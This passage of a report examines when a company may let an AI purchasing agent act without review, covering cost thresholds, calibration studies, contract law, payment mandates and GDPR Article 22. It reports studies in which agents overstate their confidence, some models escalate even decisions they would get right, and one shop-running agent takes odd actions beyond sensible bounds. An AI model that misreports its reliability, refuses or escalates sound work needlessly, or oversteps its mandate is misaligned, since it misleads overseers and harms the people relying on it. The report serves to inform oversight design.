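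Darapaneni and colleagues give an optimum of 0.78 for a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost. They get that number by using a ratio of 0.3, whereas exactly one third gives 0.67. Rounding the ratio moves the answer by 11 percentage points, and nobody has measured *h* or *β* nearly that precisely for a working agent. The book calls the model conceptual and acknowledges that there are no estimates of its parameters.

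The model also assumes perfect review, because a reviewed action costs *c* and does no harm. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of errors, and the missed errors do not spread, the optimum becomes (*c* − *hd*)/(2*hβ*). At a ratio of 0.3 and a catch rate of 80%, the agent's share rises from 0.78 to 0.84, so poor review again seems to justify more autonomy. The model also does not identify which actions to review. A company that reviews a fifth of its invoices should choose those with the most at stake. Darapaneni and colleagues accordingly recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

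A ceiling on review spending can be borrowed from information security, where Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on protection against it. A review at the break-even amount exceeds this ceiling, since it costs €20 and the expected loss is €25. The ceiling suits protection that a firm can buy in small steps, each of which helps less than the one before. A manager's review can't be divided this way, so the ceiling is a better check on the total budget for overseeing an agent than on any single approval.

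### Letting the agent's confidence decide

So far *p* has been an average for a class of invoices. If the agent could state how likely it is to be right about this invoice, the company could escalate the doubtful ones and let the others through. Rearranging the break-even rule, the agent may act alone if its probability of being right is at least

1 − *c*/(*dL*).

With *c* at €20 and *d* at 0.8, this gives:

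| Possible loss | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|
| €250 | 90% |
| €2,500 | 99% |
| €25,000 | 99.9% |
| €250,000 | 99.99% |

Such a rule catches exceptions that a spending limit misses. If an odd letterhead leaves the agent only 95% sure of a €900 invoice, the invoice goes to the manager, because the rule requires 97.2% certainty for that amount. A €7,000 rent payment that the agent has made every month for three years may go through if the agent is 99.95% sure of it.

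This is one concrete form of the requirement in *Toward a Science of Intent* that certainty must never fall as severity rises. The paper calls the set of actions an agent may take without asking a "delegation envelope". In its example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent must rebook the flight. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Within those bounds it may place a hold on the fare and draft a notification. It must ask if the increase is close to the cap, and it must not buy a ticket beyond the cap or change an international itinerary without approval. Software can check these bounds with fixed tests. Probabilities are needed when a condition requires interpretation, such as whether the travel policy the agent found is current.

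The envelope concerns the probability that an action is authorised, while the break-even rule concerns the probability that it is correct. An agent may be certain that it has found the cheapest flight but have no authority to buy it, so a company that wants both kinds of assurance has to test for each.

### How well agents know when they are wrong

A confidence threshold works only if the agent's stated figures are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the actions it rates at 99% turn out to be right. Suppose the agent reports 99.5% confidence for a group of €5,000 payments, which just meets the threshold, but is right only 97% of the time. Acting alone then costs an average of €150 per payment. A review would reduce that to €50, including the manager's time, but the manager never sees these payments because the agent's reported confidence is high enough for it to act alone.

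Agents' stated confidence has so far been much too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three AI models, then had each model inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average and succeeded 35% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Asking the models to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was correct, reduced the gap by up to 15 percentage points. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were too small to be sure of. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reading a plausible-looking solution raises a model's confidence.

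Newer models have since replaced these three, and the gap may have narrowed. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) followed agents through long tasks and still found a wide gap. Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks ended in success. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%. An agent often has to escalate midway, before it sends or pays anything, and at that stage the confidence scores predicted failure poorly.

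*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the scores can still help rank cases from more to less doubtful, though they need correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. A company can correct them using its own records. If 4% of the payments the agent rated at 99% turned out to be wrong, the company treats "99%" as 96%. It needs enough past payments at each level of confidence, and the correction may stop working when the agent or the mix of invoices changes.

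Agents also differ in how they act on a given level of confidence. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. To separate the models' caution from their confidence in their own predictions, the study told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each kind of case. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. On the fitted trend, two models would have escalated more than half of all cases even at 100%. Without the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

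DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. This alone raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, but it barely helped Qwen3.5-9B. With more time to reason as well, the two reached 87% and 79%. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a dataset it had not trained on. When they removed the accuracy figures, it made up its own figures and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model had learned arithmetic that ordinary software can already do, but it still could not supply a reliable probability for the calculation.

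Handing cases to a person whenever the predicted probability of failure is high can select the wrong cases, even if that probability is well calibrated. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents' attempts at simulated household tasks up to a certain point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among the situations with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Quitting was often best because the expert could no longer rescue the task either. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because it left the cases in the same order.

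The break-even rule depends on *p · d* for the case at hand, but the agent's confidence concerns only *p*. A controller that Zhang and colleagues trained on the results of intervening did better on 300 new tasks, where the helper was a stronger AI model. It handed over 35% of the tasks instead of 48%, and 45% succeeded instead of 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Training such a controller for purchasing would be harder, because companies can rarely replay a real payment to see what would have happened. But they can record which escalated payments the manager was able to correct, and stop escalating the kinds that review never changes, provided someone has checked that the reviewer is competent.

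### Raising a limit on a record

A company can avoid relying on the agent's opinion of itself by counting its mistakes. If the agent has handled *n* independent cases without an error, the true error rate is probably low, though not zero. An agent with error rate *p* gets through *n* cases cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

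*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean cases the upper bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. Putting this into the break-even formula gives the limit that the record supports:

*L*\* = *nc*/(3*d*).

For the medicines maker, 300 clean invoices support the €2,500 limit. Suppose the company wants the agent to sign supply contracts worth up to €250,000 alone, and reviewing each contract costs €200. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the agent's error rate must be no higher than 200/(0.8 × 250,000) = 0.1%. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean cases. One error among them would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.16% and lower the limit to about €158,000.

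The bound is deliberately cautious because, after a clean record, the most likely error rate is zero, which would justify having no limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* describes how some automated systems handle streams of changing data by adjusting their threshold after every right or wrong answer. That is too quick for rare, expensive mistakes, because an agent that gets 1% of payments wrong still has a 37% chance of making 100 correct ones in a row.

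The 3,000 cases must also resemble the decisions that the new limit will cover. An error-free record with glove invoices is weak evidence about supply contracts, where the terms are harder to read and fraudsters have more to gain. If the company signs 50 such contracts a year, collecting 3,000 cases would take 60 years. By then it will probably have replaced the underlying AI model many times, and the earlier models' results would be limited evidence about the current one. The cases must also be independent. If the same misunderstanding would affect every invoice from one supplier, hundreds of clean invoices from that supplier count for little more than one.

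A case counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed an error in it. If the company learns of mistakes only from a reviewer who catches 80% of them, it needs 3,750 apparently clean cases for the same bound, or about 22,000 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. A company that does not allow for this could raise the agent's limit because nobody saw its mistakes. The medicines maker can reduce the problem by having an auditor check a random sample of old cases thoroughly, using bank statements and calls to suppliers.

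### Ruin, harm without a price, and errors nobody has seen

The break-even rule minimises average cost, which is sensible for losses that a company can absorb repeatedly, but not for a loss that would end the company. Suppose a type of transfer has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and the medicines maker could not survive the resulting €20 million loss. A review that catches 80% of errors costs €20 and prevents an expected loss of €16, so under the rule the agent should act alone. At 50 transfers a day, the chance of bankruptcy over ten years is about 17%. Reviewing every transfer would cut that to under 4%, for €73,000 a year more than the expected losses it prevents. Most owners would gladly pay that. When a single loss could bankrupt the company, it should first decide what chance of bankruptcy it will accept, then set its controls to stay within that limit.

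Other harms have no agreed price. If the agent might enter the wrong storage temperature for a vaccine, the company needs a figure in euros for a sick patient before it can use the formula. It can instead work backwards from a proposed rule to the value the rule implies for the harm. If one batch record in a thousand is wrong, and the company decides that a €20 review that catches 80% of errors is not worthwhile, it has valued the harm from a wrong record at less than €25,000. If no manager would sign a document containing that figure, the company should not adopt the rule. Darapaneni and colleagues treat some actions, such as decisions with legal effect on a person, as outside the optimisation, so the agent's share is zero whatever a review costs. The cost of this constraint is what the company could have saved by automating those actions.

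When an agent has never taken a kind of action before, the company has no error rate to use and cannot rule out that every attempt will fail. Setting *p* to 100% gives a break-even amount of 20/0.8 = €25, so almost every case goes to a person at first, and the limit rises as cases accumulate. This works for ordinary mistakes, which show up in the first few hundred cases if they are at all common. It works much less well against a fraud that nobody has invented yet, because fraudsters can wait until the limit has risen.

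## Contracts and payments

The medicines maker's agent may not agree to a contract on non-standard terms, however low the price, because the other clauses can cost the company far more than the price.

### A €2,000 contract with three expensive clauses

Suppose the agent finds software that records warehouse temperatures for €2,000 a year. The vendor's terms include an unlimited indemnity, automatic renewal and exclusivity.

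An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, in this case whatever the vendor loses if a third party sues over the company's use of the software. If there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a €3 million claim, the clause costs an average of €1,500 a year, three quarters of the price. A lawyer who spends €200 worth of time on the contract and gets such clauses removed in 80% of cases prevents an expected loss of €1,200 in the first year alone.

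The contract also renews for three more years unless the company cancels at least 90 days before the first year ends. If everyone forgets the deadline, the company owes another €6,000. The renewal requires no decision, so there is no proposed action to check against a threshold.

Under the exclusivity clause, the company may use no other temperature software at any site. Its second plant already runs a rival product that would cost €150,000 to replace, so the company would be in breach from the first day. If the company forgot the renewal date, both this clause and the indemnity would run for another three years.

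The company could count the renewal by measuring the total commitment, €8,000, instead of the yearly price. It can't do the same for the indemnity, which has no maximum. It therefore needs a list of clauses that send a contract to a person whatever the price. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends a "never" list with unlimited liability, foreign arbitration and the transfer of intellectual property as examples. A fuller list for the medicines maker might be:

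| Clause that triggers escalation | What the company could lose |
|---|---|
| Uncapped liability, indemnity or guarantee | A sum with no upper limit |
| Exclusivity, minimum purchases or a ban on competing | The freedom to buy or sell elsewhere |
| Long automatic renewal, or no right to leave early | Years of payments that nobody decided on |
| Transfer of intellectual property, or rights over company data | A formula or dataset it cannot get back |
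| Access to personal or confidential data | Control of the data, and damages to the people concerned |
| Foreign law, courts or arbitration | More in legal costs than the dispute is worth |
| Supplier's right to change the price or terms alone | The terms that it approved |
| Settlement, waiver of a claim or admission of fault | Rights worth more than the payment |

Thoughtworks proposes that software scan drafts for forbidden terms and halt the negotiation when it finds one. The scan may miss a clause in unfamiliar wording, such as a promise to "hold the vendor harmless", which is an indemnity even though it doesn't use the word. It may also miss terms on a web page that the contract only links to. It is safer to let the agent sign only a text that the legal department has already approved, word for word. This sends more contracts to people, because small buyers usually have to accept the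 seller's form. The company can reduce the number by approving its regular suppliers' forms once, and by accepting mild versions of a clause, such as a renewal that it can cancel at a month's notice.

### How software can bind a company

The main US law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

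Section 10 gives some relief for mistakes, mainly to the person dealing with a company's electronic agent. Someone who mistypes an order can get out of the deal if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, follow the rules on returning the goods and have not benefited from them. A company whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake.

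The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template, and it has legal force only where a state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a further template intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts. Four articles of the 2024 law matter most for an agent's limits:

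- *Article 5.* A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it.
- *Article 7.* The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise the actions belong to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- *Article 8 (optional).* The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.
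- *Article 10.* Using an automated system is no excuse for breaking a legal rule.

The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists facts that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It also separates attribution from liability, so once a court has decided whose action it was, other law determines what that person owes.

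Whether a human employee's actions bind the company depends on the employee's authority. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives the standard US definitions. An employee has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the company has told them, that it wants them to act. They have apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes they may act, and that belief is traceable to something the company said or did. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing director may therefore have to honour an order it had privately forbidden. Under *Apparent Agency*, jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, so an outsider cannot rely on the employee's word alone.

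Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the doctrine of apparent authority fits software. Thoughtworks says it applies "identically" to AI agents that carry a company's logo or a title such as "Procurement Director". Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, argues that an AI agent is a tool and cannot be an agent in law, because agency is a relationship between two persons. DeMott still thinks the doctrine could help make companies liable for tools they present to outsiders. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) doubts that customers see a company and its bot as separate entities. Mik adds that if the software is a tool, its user can be liable without the doctrine.

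McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) retells an example from the Restatement in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills the owner later. When the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner has to pay for that beer too, although the dog is not anyone's agent.

The theories usually lead to the same liability, but not always. If a human buyer writes "I can sign for €100,000", that sentence alone creates no apparent authority. If an AI agent writes it, a court that regards the agent as a tool could treat the sentence as the company's own statement. DeMott points out a different drawback of treating software as a legal agent. The law generally assumes that a company knows the material facts its agents know, so the medicines maker might be treated as knowing about a warning on page 40 of a manual that only its software had processed.

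### When the agent signs above its limit

Suppose the agent accepts a €40,000 maintenance contract from a laboratory supplier in Massachusetts, under Massachusetts law. The purchasing manager should have decided, but the supplier does not know that. Courts have decided few cases about agents that sign contracts, so the likely course of events follows from the general rules:

1. *The contract forms.* Under section 14, it makes no difference that no employee saw the agent's acceptance.
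2. *The acceptance counts as the company's.* The company deployed the agent and gave it an email account to order with. Proskauer has a similar example, in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair for £250. The user may be responsible to the shop.
3. *The supplier's knowledge decides whether the limit matters.* The price is normal, and the company has paid for smaller orders from the same agent, so the supplier has no reason to suspect a limit. If the supplier had seen a notice of the limit, or had charged ten times the market rate, the company would have a much better defence.
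4. *The company performs or pays to get out.* If the work would have cost the supplier €28,000, cancelling could cost the company the lost profit of €12,000. If it lets the engineers start work, it will probably have confirmed the contract.
5. *The company looks for someone to share the loss.* It may have a claim against the agent's developer, but Proskauer notes that developers' terms tend to disclaim responsibility and may even require the user to cover the developer's losses. Any employee's responsibility is a separate, internal matter.

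The internal limit can therefore stop the agent before it signs, but after that it gives the company little protection against a supplier who didn't know about it. The company can change that by telling suppliers about the limit. Under Article 7, it can agree a procedure with them in advance, for example that a service contract counts as the company's act only after the purchasing manager confirms it. Article 5 would not override an agreement that a person must take part.

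Thoughtworks suggests an automatic notice on every message that the sender is a digital assistant with limited authority. The company has a reason to leave the spending limit out of the notice, so that suppliers cannot price contracts just below it. The company's conduct must also match the notice. Open Casebook's *Estoppel* (2024) explains that a company may be bound if it knows that an outsider wrongly believes in an agent's authority and takes no reasonable steps to correct this. A company that pays three over-limit orders without objecting will find it harder to refuse a fourth.

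### Air Canada's chatbot and later disputes

The best-known case on an AI system's promises involved an Air Canada chatbot that gave information and could not sign anything. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the fare after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused.

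In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the C$979.48 they should have cost, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

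The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings do not bind other courts. The tribunal found the airline liable for a lack of care. The airline had also relied on its contract terms without filing a copy of them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* is therefore too broad in saying the ruling established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements.

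Li (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that a Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A chatbot gave a user, Liang, the wrong location for a university campus, then promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. Liang sued the chatbot's developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, partly because an AI system cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent and partly because the developer had warned users about errors.

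UNCITRAL also starts from the premise that software has no will of its own, but it attributes the software's actions to the user. The two positions can be reconciled more easily on their facts than on their reasoning. Liang's chatbot answered general questions, and offering wagers was outside its role, while Air Canada's chatbot explained the airline's own fares. A purchasing agent that a company deploys to place orders is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot.

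In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed an injunction that Amazon had won to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of customers' accounts. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the user had accessed Amazon's servers. The ruling concerned access to computers, not contracts, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it may give developers some protection. A contract court that followed the same logic would also consider the user's responsibility first.

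In common-law countries, a company can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so a person who checks an agent's offers within the hour may be able to undo a mistake that would be binding by the next day. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car.

### Payment mandates and spending sessions

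Payment systems can record the limits on an agent's authority where outsiders can see them. In September 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It records permissions in "mandates", documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The launch version had three kinds. An intent mandate states what the user wants and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present. Users sign the cart mandate if they are present for the purchase. Otherwise, they sign the intent mandate beforehand, and the agent may buy once the conditions are met.

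A spending session works more like a prepaid card. The company sets a spending limit and an expiry time, and the agent can make several payments within them without asking again. Suppose the medicines maker opens a session with one supplier for €2,500, ending on Friday at 18:00. The agent buys gloves for €900 and filters for €1,100. A third order, for €600, fails because only €500 remains. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe also launched in September 2025, similarly uses payment tokens restricted to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time.

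The seller or payment provider can automatically check the signature, the amount and the expiry time, but would find it much harder to check whether these are the filters the laboratory needs. When the user is away, the agent may make that judgement alone.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design for company software, identifies three conditions for such checks to be reliable. Every route to an action must pass through a correctly working checkpoint, the signing keys must be safe, and the action carried out must be identical to the one checked. The first condition is easy to miss in purchasing. A strict limit on the agent's card achieves little if the agent can also order on 30 days' credit, because the company will still owe the money when the payment system refuses a €40,000 invoice.

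Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, observes that agents' wallets can move money without becoming legally responsible. The loss from a bad payment therefore falls on one of the businesses involved:

| Payment (invented example) | Within the signed permission? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| €2,900 from a session capped at €2,500 | No | The provider or seller that let it through |
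| €2,000 for the wrong filters | Yes, if it covers any filters | The company, unless the seller accepts returns |
| €2,400 after the company cut its internal limit to €1,000 but left the session open | Yes | The company |

A mandate provides evidence, but payment law and the parties' contracts determine who bears the loss. In the European Union, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, though business customers can agree to weaker protection than consumers have. In the United States, a business may have to bear the loss from an unauthorised bank transfer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure and complied with any written restriction from the customer on which payment orders to accept. As with suppliers, the medicines maker is better protected if it gives the bank its limit in writing.

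### Who should sign routine contracts

The best argument for letting agents negotiate is that many small contracts otherwise get no negotiation. In 2021, Walmart's Canadian arm tried Pactum's negotiation software with 89 suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5% on the spending concerned. The result is encouraging, though some of the saving may have come simply from asking suppliers whom buyers had no time to approach. The software worked within limits that the buyers had set, so the trial is weaker evidence for letting an agent decide which terms to accept.

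An agent with a wider mandate made stranger mistakes. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent a three-year shop lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and the instruction to make a profit. Thoughtworks reports that the agent opened the shop, bought stock and hired staff, and that a person later ratified the hiring. The agent also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a botched form, and scheduled no one to work on opening day. One experiment can't show how often agents make such errors, and Thoughtworks sells a framework for preventing them.

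Having a person sign a contract gives the company a last chance to notice a bad clause, which is worth the delay when the terms are unfamiliar. This check adds little for a €900 order on a form the legal department has already approved. The medicines maker can let its agent sign such orders and have a person sign the rest.

An agent that negotiates by email can complete a contract before anyone signs, so reserving the signature for a person is not enough. *Artificial acceptance*, by the UK law firm Cripps, warns that a user can also be bound by online terms its AI system accepts, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. The company should therefore block the agent from accepting unapproved online terms and have its software mark every negotiating message "subject to contract", the usual English wording to show that a proposal is not binding until both sides sign.

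## Decisions about people

The break-even rule counts only what a mistake costs the company, but the person a decision is about usually bears most of the loss. Suppose the medicines maker also has its agent sort job applications, and 5% of the agent's rejections are wrong. A five-minute check by the personnel manager costs €5 and catches 80% of those mistakes, so it pays for itself only if a wrong rejection costs the company more than €125. If the next candidate is about as good, the company loses almost nothing, so the rule would let the agent reject people alone, even though a wrongly rejected candidate may lose a year's salary.

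For hiring, dismissal, credit and public benefits, the legal threshold depends mostly on the kind of effect a decision has on the person, and the amount of money hardly matters. A phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In that case, the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data. Canada's impact levels for government systems also depend more on consequences than on sums.

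### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if the person never objects.

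A dismissal or the refusal of a benefit has legal effects. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Moving a packer's shift by an hour would not normally have such a significant effect, but a roster that keeps cutting one packer's paid hours might.

Companies might try to avoid the EU's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by adding an employee who clicks "confirm". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 rule this out. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

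A company may still leave a significant decision entirely to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

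Consent rarely helps an employer, because someone who wants the job has little freedom to refuse. The contract exception is more useful, since the 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with an exceptionally high number of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The medicines maker could hardly claim this for 400 applications, which one person can read in a week.

Article 22, including its right to human review, does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision. A candidate rejected by a careless recruiter may therefore have fewer rights than one lawfully rejected by software.

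### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked what data SCHUFA held. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that Article 22 can still cover SCHUFA, because calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had taken no decision, and the bank generally could not because it did not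 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

According to Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. Credit scoring remains lawful if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the question of whether German law provided one to the German court, which had already expressed serious doubts.

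The reasoning could extend to recruitment. If a vendor scores the medicines maker's applicants and the company rejects nearly everyone below 60 points, the vendor's score may be the decision. When the company runs its own agent, it both produces the score and makes the final decision, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The deciding question is then simply whether the personnel manager adds anything to the score.

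### What counts as a human decision

The GDPR does not define human involvement, and later laws do so in varying detail. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone who assesses this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may add detail by regulation.

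The UK act is also more permissive than the GDPR. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant decisions, provided it informs people, lets them make their case and contest the result, and offers human intervention. The tighter restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data.

By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account or contract of someone who works through an app such as Uber. The same applies to any equally harmful decision, even if the worker consents to an automated one. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not punish staff for doing so. Workers can request a review of such decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to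 write the directive into national law.

California's privacy agency has its own rules on automated decision-making technology. Companies that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and they apply when technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three requirements, the company must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. A company can refuse job applicants an opt-out if its tool only assesses their ability to do the work and does not unlawfully discriminate.

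Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs the design of high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and assessing creditworthiness or entitlement to benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Article 26 requires the employer or lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to take each decision.

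An amendment moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk category also covers software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. If the medicines maker's agent learns to give night shifts to the workers who complain least, the company is probably running a high-risk system.

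| Rule | Authority | Information | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | All relevant data | Enough to change the decision | No rule |
| UK act | Left to regulations and guidance | Left to regulations and guidance | Left to regulations and guidance | No rule |
| Platform Work Directive | To override the system | No detailed rule for the reviewer | Competence and training | Enough staff; reply within two weeks |
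| California | To make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret the output | No rule |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, override or reverse the output | The system's capacities and limits | Competence and training | "Necessary support" |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. If the personnel manager has three hours to review 400 applications, each gets 27 seconds. Even with full authority and every document on screen, the manager may be unable to reach a judgement in that time.

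### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The change would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them in the same three cases that are now exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

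The proposal would also change the contract exception. Currently, a worker can argue that automation was unnecessary because a person could have decided just as well. That argument would no longer be enough on its own.

Governments have resisted the first change more than the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi noted that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the new structure. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the provision worded as a right, but its preamble still lets a company automate a decision that a person could also take.

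The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has settled its position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the institutions adopt a new text, the current Article 22 applies.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in the decisions. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result.

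In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The appeal ruling on the same process is more convincing, because a second reviewer adds little if neither can find out what happened or reach a different conclusion. Uber lost because it could not prove what its reviewers knew and were able to do, so a company that relies on human review needs evidence of both.

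In related cases, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked how software matched them with passengers, set fares and used ratings. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to a later €825 million fine on Uber.

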